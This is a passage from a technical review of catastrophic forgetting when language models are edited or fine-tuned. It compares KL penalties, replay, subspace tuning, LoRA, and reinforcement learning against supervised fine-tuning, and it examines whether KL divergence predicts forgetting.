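The collapse follows from the update formula. For editors of this kind, Kwon and colleagues prove that the update depends on the protected text only through C, the matrix of input overlaps in ROME's formula. Their penalty is Fisher-weighted, and its matrix splits into one part for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs. The output part cancels if the edit has to fit the new facts exactly. There is therefore almost no protection for directions that are common in code and maths problems but rare in Wikipedia,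 however much Wikipedia text the developer collects.

They first computed C from the actual training mixture of OLMo-2, an open model whose training data are public, instead of from Wikipedia. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 48.5% with this mixture and 35.2% with Wikipedia. On HumanEval, a test of code writing, it was 23.8% with the mixture and 14.0% with Wikipedia. The editing scores fell slightly.

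Most developers don't have the original data, so Kwon and colleagues let the model generate its own. They give it one random token, let it continue, and compute C from the text. This resembles Robins's 1995 method of feeding random inputs to a trained network, except that Robins used the samples as extra training examples, while Kwon and colleagues use them to define a constraint. Starting from the usual beginning-of-text token worked less well, because instruction-tuned models then mostly produce chat-like openings such as "Certainly!".

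The choice of text made a large difference in Qwen3-8B. After 20,000 edits applied together with AlphaEdit, the model scored 79.9% on GSM8K with its own text and 10.9% with Wikipedia. After 5,000 edits applied one after another, it scored 56.6% and 0.2%, respectively. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the collapse may be a loss of the expected answer format rather than mathematical ability, though the model would be equally useless for these problems in practice. Their experiments cover two editors and instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters. They warn that a model with very repetitive outputs could generate too little text that uses its rarer abilities to protect them.

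## Experiments on fine-tuning large models with small datasets

Most fine-tuning teaches a model a whole task or subject from hundreds or thousands of examples. Most of the answers the model gave before fine-tuning are still right, so in principle it could keep giving them. In December 2025, Riemer and colleagues used a KL penalty to preserve nearly all of the model's earlier answers. In October 2026, Chavan and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty on a different model and dataset, and it didn't reduce forgetting.

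### A KL penalty with a thousand examples

Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on five tasks: simplifying a text, replying to someone in a given emotional state, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. Each model learned one task at a time from 1,000 examples, using rank-32 LoRA adapters, which have less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model.

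The experiments measured new learning with BERTScore, which scores how similar a generated text is to a reference answer, using a language model's internal representations of their words. All four models scored about 81 before training. The experiments measured forgetting with the average score on six benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction following. The two scales differ, so a one-point gain in BERTScore can't be compared directly with a one-point drop in the benchmark average.

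Without a penalty, the models gained 2.5 points on the new tasks and lost 15.4 on the general benchmarks. The 14-billion-parameter model fell from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below the 48.1 that the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored before fine-tuning.

Riemer and colleagues then added a reverse KL penalty on the fine-tuning inputs. They also tried replay with OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, in place of Qwen's unpublished training data. Each cell below gives the points lost on the general benchmarks, then the points gained on the new task, averaged over the four models. A negative loss means the general benchmark scores improved slightly.

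| KL strength | No replay | 1 web text per example | 3 web texts per example | 7 web texts per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 4.6 / 2.5 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 2.8 / 2.6 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 2.0 / 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 / 1.8 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.1 / 1.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.7 | −0.2 / 0.4 | −0.1 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

A penalty strength of 0.01 removed 92% of the loss and kept 72% of the gain. A strength of 0.001 removed just under half of the loss and raised the gain by 0.2 points. Riemer and colleagues argue that the gain rose because the penalty makes the model less likely to rely on accidental features of the prompts, but such a small difference is weak support for that idea.

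The penalty's effect varied between models. At a strength of 0.01, the 3-billion-parameter model lost only 0.1 points and gained 1.8, compared with a gain of 2.1 without the penalty. The largest model still lost 2.0 points, and its gain fell from 2.9 to 1.7. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength for each model.

This result is better than the two-parameter example would suggest. In that example, a KL penalty on the new input alone did far more damage than full retraining. A likely reason is that the penalty there constrained only one number, whereas a language model produces a distribution over its vocabulary at every position in the text. A thousand ordinary English prompts and answers therefore restrict far more combinations of parameters, including many that matter for other text.

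Replay with one web text per example cut the loss by about two thirds and left new learning almost unchanged. Adding more web text helped little. The web pages may contain too little of what some benchmarks test, such as code or precise formatting instructions. Similarly, Wikipedia text failed to protect maths and coding in Kwon and colleagues' fact-editing experiments. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text the model had written, but it was too repetitive to make much difference. Kwon and colleagues later got more useful samples by starting each one from a random token.

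### What the penalty and replay cost

A training step consists of a forward pass, which computes the outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Riemer and colleagues treat the two passes as requiring the same amount of computation in full fine-tuning. A KL penalty needs a third pass, through the base model, so it multiplies the computation by 1.5. It also normally requires a second copy of the model in memory.

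LoRA removes the need for a second copy of the model, because switching off its additions turns the fine-tuned model back into the base model. The program still has to run the base model separately, because once one addition changes a layer's output, every later layer receives different inputs. It is therefore doubtful that the extra pass takes little compute with LoRA, as Riemer and colleagues argue.

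Replaying one web text per example doubles the computation, and replaying three quadruples it. With only 1,000 examples, most developers have enough computing power even for three. Combining one web text per example with a KL penalty of strength 0.001 removed 82% of the loss and kept all of the gain. Using three web texts instead of one removed another 5%.

### Reasoning traces and a penalty that didn't help

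Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning traces, which are long answers that work through a problem before giving the result. They trained all the parameters and added a reverse KL penalty over the answer tokens. They measured general capability by averaging scores on five benchmarks, which cover science, broad knowledge, school maths, coding and instruction following. The base model averaged 78.0.

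| KL strength | Finance: new task / general | Science: new task / general |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 / 23.6 | not run |
| 0.001 | 73.4 / 23.2 | 81.7 / 62.5 |
| 0.01 | 71.3 / 21.3 | 79.7 / 60.1 |
| 0.1 | 66.0 / 10.6 | 75.9 / 64.3 |

On the finance data, the strongest penalty gave the worst results. School maths accuracy fell from 94.4% to 41.8% without a penalty and to 14.2% with the strongest one. Coding accuracy fell from 92.1% to 24.4% without a penalty and to zero with the strongest. The base model scored 70.5 on the finance task in the paper's main comparison, so fine-tuning without a penalty had improved the finance score by only about three points, and the strongest penalty apparently left the model worse at finance than before fine-tuning.

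The science results are less informative because they include no run without a penalty for comparison. General capability fell by 14 to 18 points at every penalty strength, with no clear trend. The evidence against the penalty therefore comes mainly from the finance data.

Another remedy also failed after training on finance. Chavan and colleagues tried to repair fine-tuned models with ReInvoke, a method based on KL divergence. The base model's general score was 81.0. Repair raised the fine-tuned models' scores from 34.7 to 73.7 after training on pathology, from 36.3 to 75.3 after medicine, and from 55.5 to 70.3 after science. After finance, the score fell from 23.7 to 22.5. Pulling the outputs back towards the base model recovered much of the lost capability in three of the four subjects, but it also undid some of the new learning.

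### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two sets of experiments differ in many ways at once.

| | Riemer and colleagues | Chavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode |
| Parameters trained | LoRA on three attention matrices per layer | All |
| Answers | Short texts | Long reasoning traces |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
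| Examples per step | 8 | 16 |
| General points lost without a penalty | 9 to 21 | 54 on finance |

The two studies probably also differed in the number of training steps. One pass through 1,000 examples takes 125 steps at Riemer and colleagues' batch size. Chavan and colleagues trained on thousands of examples per subject, and some of their runs made five passes. Neither team varied these conditions one at a time while using the penalty, so the explanations below are untested.

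The same nominal strength may have meant different things. Suppose the base model gives a training token a probability of 0.01, and the penalty has strength λ per token. The fine-tuned probability p that minimises the loss plus the reverse KL penalty satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.01 / 0.99) + 1/(λp)

With λ = 0.1, p is 0.996, so the penalty hardly limits how closely the model fits this token. With λ = 1, p is 0.28, and with λ = 10 it is 0.06. Yet in Riemer and colleagues' experiments, a strength of 0.1 prevented nearly three quarters of the new learning. This would make sense if their program summed the divergence over all the tokens of an answer but averaged the ordinary loss. With an answer of 100 tokens, a strength of 0.1 would act like 10, and 0.001 like 0.1. In that case, Chavan and colleagues may have tested only penalties that were too weak. A weak penalty would explain why forgetting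 continued at 0.001, but not why it became so much worse at 0.1.

Other researchers use far larger penalty strengths. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught several language models a made-up verb, "blorked", from ten sentence patterns. To limit forgetting, they added a reverse KL penalty at each step, summed over every token in 100 random sentences from Wikipedia and books. They searched strengths between 1 and 5,000 and chose the one that gave the lowest loss on passive sentences with the new verb. That criterion favours new learning, so they separately rejected models that did badly on sentences with ordinary verbs. The study was about grammar, and its results don't show how much forgetting the penalty prevented. A developer can't reuse a strength from another study without checking how each program sums or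 averages the divergence.

Long answers could also weaken the penalty. During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a given answer, but in use it predicts from the tokens it has already generated. A small change near the start of a long answer can therefore lead to text that the penalty never covered, and a reasoning trace has many more tokens in which this can happen.

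Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) address this in *RAFT* by measuring the divergence on answers sampled from the model during training. They fine-tuned three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters on roughly 2,000 question–answer pairs per subject. When they fine-tuned one of these models, SmolLM3-3B, on questions about culture, raising the fixed penalty strength from 0.1 to 1.0 increased its score on a general question-answering benchmark from 57.5% to 64.5%, compared with 68.0% for the base model. Accuracy on the culture questions fell from 16.7% to 15.0%. These percentages fit a test of about 60 questions, in which case the model got one fewer answer right.

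The method uses forward KL over the 512 tokens to which the base model assigns the highest probability, and it gives the base model the correct answer before computing those probabilities. The KL term therefore teaches the new answer as well as preserving the old style. Without the KL term, fine-tuning on the same improved answers gave 14.7% on the new subject and 58.5% on the general benchmark. Li and colleagues got their best result, 19.7% and 65.0%, by adjusting the term's weight at every step to keep the two parts of the loss about equal.

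Which parameters are trained could also matter. Riemer and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers, which are the layers ROME edits to change facts. Their KL penalty had to control only low-rank changes to the attention layers, while Chavan and colleagues used one to control changes to every weight in the model.

In another experiment, closer to the earlier conditions, Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on shorter answers about tool use, medicine and science. The model lost only 5.5 to 11.3 points of general capability. Long traces may therefore cause much of the forgetting, although the model and the benchmarks changed too. The experiment didn't test the KL penalty, which would have been most informative in this setting.

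### Confining updates to the weakest directions

Chavan and colleagues propose a different remedy, Subspace Tuning (SST). It uses the method that did best in their eight-example test, which confines every optimiser step to the weakest 1% of a weight matrix's singular directions. This leaves 1,681 trainable parameters in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, compared with 262,144 in a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

With SST, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' outputs on Wikipedia text was two to four times smaller than with unconstrained training, even though SST does not directly limit the change in the outputs or the distance from θ0.

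Such a small space can be too restrictive. Chavan and colleagues therefore sometimes refresh the protected directions by recomputing them from the current weights every 100 or every 10 steps. As the directions rotate, parts of the original protected space become free. These are average scores over science, finance, pathology and medicine:

| Method on Qwen3-8B | New task | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
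| Base model | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| Sculpting | 77.9 | 54.9 |
| OPLoRA | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| OPLoRA, protecting 99% of directions | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| SST | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| SST, refresh every 100 steps | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| SST, refresh every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |
| Self-distillation | 80.1 | 60.3 |
| Self-distillation with SST, refresh every 10 steps | 80.2 | 78.9 |

Sculpting and OPLoRA are earlier methods that also protect strong directions. Sculpting projects the gradient before the optimiser rescales it, and removes only the part of a change whose input and output directions are both protected. OPLoRA places a LoRA addition between two fixed projections, and normally protects 16 to 128 directions per matrix. Protecting 99% of the directions improved OPLoRA's retention by ten points, so a large part of SST's advantage comes from how many directions it protects.

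SST without refresh almost eliminated forgetting while matching plain fine-tuning on the new tasks. But nearly all of the improvement on those tasks came from science, where accuracy rose from 60.2% to 80.1%. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.3% on pathology and from 74.8% to 72.4% on medicine, and it is easy to score well on retention when the model learns nothing useful. With a refresh every 10 steps, accuracy in both medical subjects rose above the base model's, but the general score fell to 72.3 after pathology and 71.2 after medicine. SST therefore still has a trade-off between learning and retention, though a much better one than plain fine-tuning.

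The best combination uses SST to change the update and self-distillation to change the training data. In self-distillation, the model learns from answers in its own style instead of the original reference answers. Adding SST to self-distillation raised the general score from 60.3 to 78.9 with no loss on the new tasks.

SST helped less on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It halved the loss in general performance after tool-use training, from 11.3 to 5.6 points, and reduced it from 7.1 to 4.7 after medical training. After science training, the model lost 5.7 points with SST and 5.5 without it. Chavan and colleagues had loosened the protection to 90% in that case so that the model could learn the task. The effect also varied between benchmarks. After tool-use training, the model scored 70.4% on instruction following with SST and 45.7% without it. But on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the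 most plausible continuation of a short passage, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 65.5% with SST and only to 74.3% without it.

Chavan and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in the main comparison except Sculpting and OPLoRA, without tuning it for each method. When they varied the rate tenfold on the finance data, SST's results changed much less than those of plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning also reached the highest new-task scores at the lowest rate, so a well-tuned baseline would probably do better than the one in the table. Chavan and colleagues say a fully tuned comparison remains to be done.

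Without refresh, SST adds 1.5% to the time of each step on eight graphics cards. Refreshing every 10 steps raises this to 38%, or about 5% if the cards divide the work.

### Parameter distance and feature distance

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) directly compared a parameter-distance penalty with a penalty on what the network computes. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that had learned to match 400 million images with their descriptions, on ten image classification tasks, from textures to satellite photographs.

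One remedy was L2-SP, which penalizes the squared distance from the base parameters. The other, LDIFS, penalizes the squared distance between the base and fine-tuned models' features, the numbers their internal layers produce for an image. It uses several layers because preserving only the last layer's features didn't work well. Like a KL penalty, LDIFS constrains how the network responds to given inputs, but it acts on these features instead of the final probabilities.

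To measure forgetting on another dataset, Mukhoti and colleagues froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on its features, before and after fine-tuning. These are averages over the ten tasks, with the same procedure for starting the new task's classifier in each case:

| Method | Accuracy on new task | Change in accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.6% | −2.6 points |
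| L2-SP | 90.7% | +0.3 points |
| Feature distance | 91.7% | +0.9 points |

L2-SP prevented the average loss on other datasets but lowered the score on the new task by almost a point. The feature penalty retained more without lowering the new-task score. The difference was larger in the hardest case, fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, where scores on other datasets fell by 8.7 points with plain fine-tuning, 2.1 with L2-SP and 0.3 with the feature penalty.

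On the smallest dataset, which had 1,880 images of textures, both penalties improved accuracy on the new task as well as retention. New-task accuracy was 72.2% with plain fine-tuning, 74.6% with L2-SP and 75.3% with the feature penalty. This fits the original purpose of L2-SP, which was to improve accuracy when training images are few.

The feature penalty used only the new task's images, yet it also kept the features of unrelated photographs close to their original values. New inputs were again a good enough substitute for old ones. However, the measure can understate forgetting, because a new classifier can recover classes that the fine-tuned model would mislabel. It would therefore miss the kind of forgetting that ruined EWC's results on digits with ten shared outputs.

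For language models, there is less evidence on parameter-distance penalties than on KL penalties. Gupta and colleagues' L2 penalty greatly improved long sequences of fact edits in Llama-3-8B, but editing a few matrices is a much easier case than training a whole model on a new subject. Li and colleagues rejected both EWC and L2-SP without testing them, arguing that they ignore the model's behaviour and are too resource-intensive at this scale.

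The objection about memory and computation applies mainly to EWC. At two bytes per number, a copy of an 8-billion-parameter base model takes 16 GB. L2-SP needs only that copy, while a KL penalty in full fine-tuning also needs an extra forward pass. EWC needs the copy, another 16 GB for the Fisher information, and suitable text for estimating it.

### Whether LoRA is enough by itself

Many developers expect LoRA to limit forgetting because it trains few parameters. LoRA also makes ordinary weight decay useful, because shrinking LoRA's additions to the weights towards zero pulls the model back towards its original weights, θ0.

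Riemer and colleagues object that a low-rank addition can still change every entry of the weight matrix it is added to. The 15.4-point loss they reported shows that LoRA alone can fail badly. But they used LoRA in every run, so we can't tell from this result whether full fine-tuning would have done more damage.

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat by training low-rank additions to the weights, with ranks from 8 to 256. Each run trained on either instructions with worked answers or recent news articles, for 260 steps of 32 examples each. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on the base model's next-token predictions for Wikipedia text. Unlike accuracy, this measure counts cases where the model replaces one wrong answer with another.

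At any given step, higher ranks learned more and forgot more. But when Kalajdzievski plotted forgetting against the loss on the new data, the runs for all ranks fell close to one straight line for each dataset. When that loss fell by 0.1, forgetting rose by about 0.17 for the instructions and 0.11 for the news. The lines accounted for 95% and 97% of the variation, respectively.

Some of this fit is expected, because both quantities change steadily during training. The more informative result is that changing the rank did not reduce forgetting for a given amount of learning. A low rank, like early stopping or the L2 penalty in the two-parameter model, mostly reduces forgetting by reducing learning. The experiment covered one base model, and Kalajdzievski found that the straight line tended to underestimate forgetting when the number of parameters was very different or when other fine-tuning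 methods were used.

Fine-tuning changed the model's answers much more than its accuracy. After 200 steps on the instruction data, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave a different answer from the base model on 32.8% of the questions.

### Larger models don't reliably forget less

Forgetting grew steadily with size among Riemer and colleagues' models, from 9.3 points in the smallest to 20.9 in the largest. Larger models started with higher scores, but the proportion lost also rose, from 19% to 31%. Mukhoti and colleagues found the opposite in image models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a base-sized CLIP model lost 2.2 points on other datasets and a large one lost 1.5. Two other families of models showed the same pattern.

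Chavan and colleagues' results on science data suggest that training length affects the comparison. The table lists the points lost on general benchmarks.

| Training on science data | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, two passes | 18.6 | 27.1 | 25.5 | 17.2 | 15.6 |
| Plain, five passes | 30.4 | 36.5 | 33.9 | 37.7 | not run |
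| SST, five passes | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | not run |

The 14-billion-parameter model had lost less than any of the smaller ones after two passes, but the most after five. Kalajdzievski suggests that larger language models forget more mainly because they fit the new data more closely. This would explain part of the pattern, since a large model keeps fitting details of the examples on every extra pass. With SST, however, the larger models lost the least. They have a larger number of weak directions, which may be enough for them to learn the task without disturbing the strong ones.

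## Which measurements predict forgetting

KL penalties have had mixed results, so it is unclear which kind of change goes together with forgetting. To find out, researchers have fine-tuned many copies of a model in different ways, measured how much each copy changed, and checked which measurement best tracks the drop in performance on earlier tasks. In one carefully controlled comparison, forward KL on the new task's inputs tracked forgetting best, and parameter distances did much worse. Later studies found a weaker relationship, and sometimes none.

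### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, the most common form of on-policy training. They used GRPO without a KL penalty. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours the answers that score above the average for that prompt. Right answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored 0.

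The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The worked answers needed for SFT came from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. Six general benchmarks measured forgetting in the language model, and a drawer-opening task measured it in the robot-control model.

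Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention that reinforcement learning and SFT achieved at each level of new-task accuracy. As new-task accuracy rose, scores on earlier tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on earlier ones.

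### ParityMNIST

Finding the reason required training to convergence hundreds of times, which would have taken too much compute with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on 500 images of digits and 500 images of clothing. For the digits, the network could name any digit of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. This imitates language tasks in which many answers are equally good.

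They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured its accuracy on clothing. The SFT labels followed an arbitrary convention, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved during training, with learning rates that varied more than 300-fold. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting at the same new-task accuracy.

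For each measured change, they fitted a quadratic curve to the forgetting in all the runs. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on new inputs | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on new inputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation on new inputs (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities on new inputs | 0.56 |
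| Fisher-weighted distance between parameters | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change (the most it can stretch any input) | 0.58 |
| L1 weight change (the summed absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Change in hidden activations, L1 / L2 | 0.52 / 0.55 |

When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve, as did SFT runs with two different labelling conventions. The Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting much less accurately, even though its weights were computed from inputs of the earlier task, which the KL measurement never used. One likely reason is that high learning rates moved the parameters too far for the Fisher approximation to hold.

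In the language models, forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. The R² values for the other measurements come only from ParityMNIST. All of these values measure how well a curve matches the runs it was fitted to, which is an easier test than predicting forgetting in new runs.

### Choosing labels that keep KL small

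If KL determines forgetting, SFT should cause very little forgetting when its labels are correct and as close as possible to the base model's own answers. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and the base model assigns 0.18 to each even digit and 0.02 to each odd digit. The closest distribution that is always correct gives each even digit 0.2 and each odd digit 0. Its reverse KL from the base model is ln(0.2/0.18) = 0.11, whereas always answering 0 has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.18) = 1.71.

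Shenfeld and colleagues drew labels from these nearest distributions, which they call the oracle, and a network trained on them with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. They also used SFT to train a network on answers from one already trained with reinforcement learning, and the SFT network matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. So SFT's disadvantage came from its labels, not its loss function.

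This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters chose the labels in advance and correctly predicted the result. But it doesn't isolate the effect of KL divergence, because labels close to the base model's predictions also produce smaller gradients, which probably reduce changes to the parameters and internal features too.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model

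Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tested separately whether each difference reduces forgetting. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers retained about as much as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from fixed sets of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT. The better retention therefore came from training on the model's own answers.

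They also give a theoretical reason. Suppose the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that B and C are both right. Sampling answers and discarding the wrong ones leaves B with 0.75 and C with 0.25. To see that no other always-right distribution is closer in reverse KL, let p be the model's distribution, S the set of right answers, and q any distribution over S. Then

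KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p given S) − ln p(S)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p conditioned on S. So the smallest possible divergence here is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, while a model that always answers C has a divergence of 2.30.

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO move the model towards this filtered distribution, then sample and filter again. *RL's Razor* proves that this process converges to the always-right model closest to the base model in reverse KL. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a model family that contains an always-right model. The family must also be an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Each step must fit the filtered distribution almost exactly, and the errors over all steps must add up to a finite total.

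Neural networks generally don't form an exponential family, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem's assumption about exact fitting also matters. If the model in the example has a separate adjustable score for each answer, one exact gradient step raises B's score three times as much as C's, because B is three times as likely. B's lead over C grows until B has nearly all the probability, with a reverse KL of 1.20 instead of the nearest solution's 0.92. That is still much closer to the base model than always answering C, so the theorem describes a real tendency, but ordinary reinforcement learning need not find the nearest solution.

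### Old samples and fresh samples

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, SFT gained 11.1 points on the new task and lost 38.5 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Their GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

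One baseline, Self-SFT, conflicts with the simple theory. The initial model writes five answers to each question, and SFT then trains it on the correct ones. These answers come from the filtered distribution, which is the always-correct distribution nearest to the initial model, so the model should forget very little. But after training on general knowledge, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. Its forward KL was 39.3 with Self-SFT and 4.1 with GRPO.

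A likely explanation is that five samples can't represent all the ways of wording a long answer, so repeated training teaches the model those particular wordings. ParityMNIST has only ten possible answers, so the distribution is much easier to learn from samples. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched its usual accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting.

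One explanation for the advantage of on-policy training comes from a simulation in which the model's output distribution has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The new-task peak starts in the wrong place. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises KL(target ‖ model) using samples from the new target. This stretches the new peak and then takes probability from the old one. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ target) and mostly slides the new peak into place. By the time the model covered 90% of the new target, SFT had lost 12 percentage points of its overlap with the old peak, while reinforcement learning had left that peak largely intact. With a single peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT, and with two peaks it also began to forget when the new target was far away.

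Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a similar result for Gaussian bumps of equal shape. Training on new data with the SFT objective reduces the old bump's weight to zero. The reinforcement learning objective preserves that weight and shifts the bump's position by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the distance between the bumps grows. The comparison is uneven, though, because the reinforcement learning target includes the old bump, which is missing from the SFT data. In practice, a KL penalty could supply that information, but Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually retained old abilities without one.

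### Why changes on new inputs might track forgetting

KL measured on pictures of digits gives no direct information about how a network classifies clothing. In the two-parameter model, plain fine-tuning and the least damaging exact fit have the same KL on the new input, but plain fine-tuning does about 25 times as much damage. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for the relationship between KL and forgetting.

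Runs with the same base model and new task may change the network in similar directions, so that KL mainly measures how far each run went. In the two-parameter model, any movement (t, t) raises the old loss by 50.5t² and has a KL of 2t² on the new input. Across such runs, KL would predict the rise in old loss with an R² of exactly 1, even though it doesn't show which direction is safe. This would also explain why a relationship could be strong within one experiment and differ between tasks.

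Two further measurements suggest that training which changes a model more on new inputs also disturbs it more elsewhere. During ParityMNIST training, steps that produced a larger KL change on digits also pointed more towards higher loss on clothing. In language models with similar new-task accuracy, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56. Both findings are correlations and don't explain how the changes spread.

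### Tests in other settings

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across models, methods and tasks, so a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation. KL values were especially hard to compare between tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a KL of 34.9 after GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After Self-SFT on general knowledge, it had a KL of 3.0 but lost 14.0 points. Differences in answer length may account for some of this, but KL also ranked methods incorrectly within the general-knowledge task, where SFT on another model's answers had a higher KL than Self-SFT (9.2) but lost fewer points (11.9).

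In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the relationship in models that learn new facts from 5,000 invented news passages and 3,226 biomedical documents. The table gives the correlation between KL on the training data and the decline in each ability, so a positive correlation is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' result.

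| Model and new documents | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six runs. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, which left less variation to explain. The results are therefore too weak to confirm or refute a general law.

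Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. This gradient-free method makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic puzzles and tested its earlier abilities with HellaSwag. HellaSwag accuracy fell as KL rose with evolution strategies, but stayed stable across a wider range of KL values with GRPO.

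Abdi and colleagues conclude that KL is a less reliable indicator of forgetting across GRPO and evolution strategies. Their evidence comes from one model and one old task, and their GRPO runs included a weak KL penalty. Still, evolution strategies can cause forgetting even though they train on nearly on-policy answers, written by slightly altered copies of the current model. The random alterations can accumulate in directions that have little effect on the reward but damage other abilities.

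Evolution strategies changed the weights about a thousand times as much as GRPO, under which about 95% of the weights barely moved. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to both the size of the change and the number of weights changed. Size is the more plausible cause, because Shenfeld and colleagues had found that apparently sparse updates in reinforcement learning came from a low-precision number format, which rounds away very small changes. At higher precision the updates were no longer sparse, but performance stayed the same.

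*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) also found a mismatch between KL and retention. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with reinforcement learning preserved more of its earlier abilities than SFT did, despite a larger KL from the base model. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and the paper identified 297 that the base model relied on to answer chemistry questions. About 68% of these remained in use after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT.

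This isn't a direct test of the law, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on earlier tasks instead of the new one, and they don't report its values. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the reinforcement learning results reflect both kinds of training. They identified the heads using chemistry questions, so the overlap doesn't directly show whether the mechanisms behind older abilities survived. Still, their result is a reminder that KL measures harmless changes in wording as well as lost abilities.

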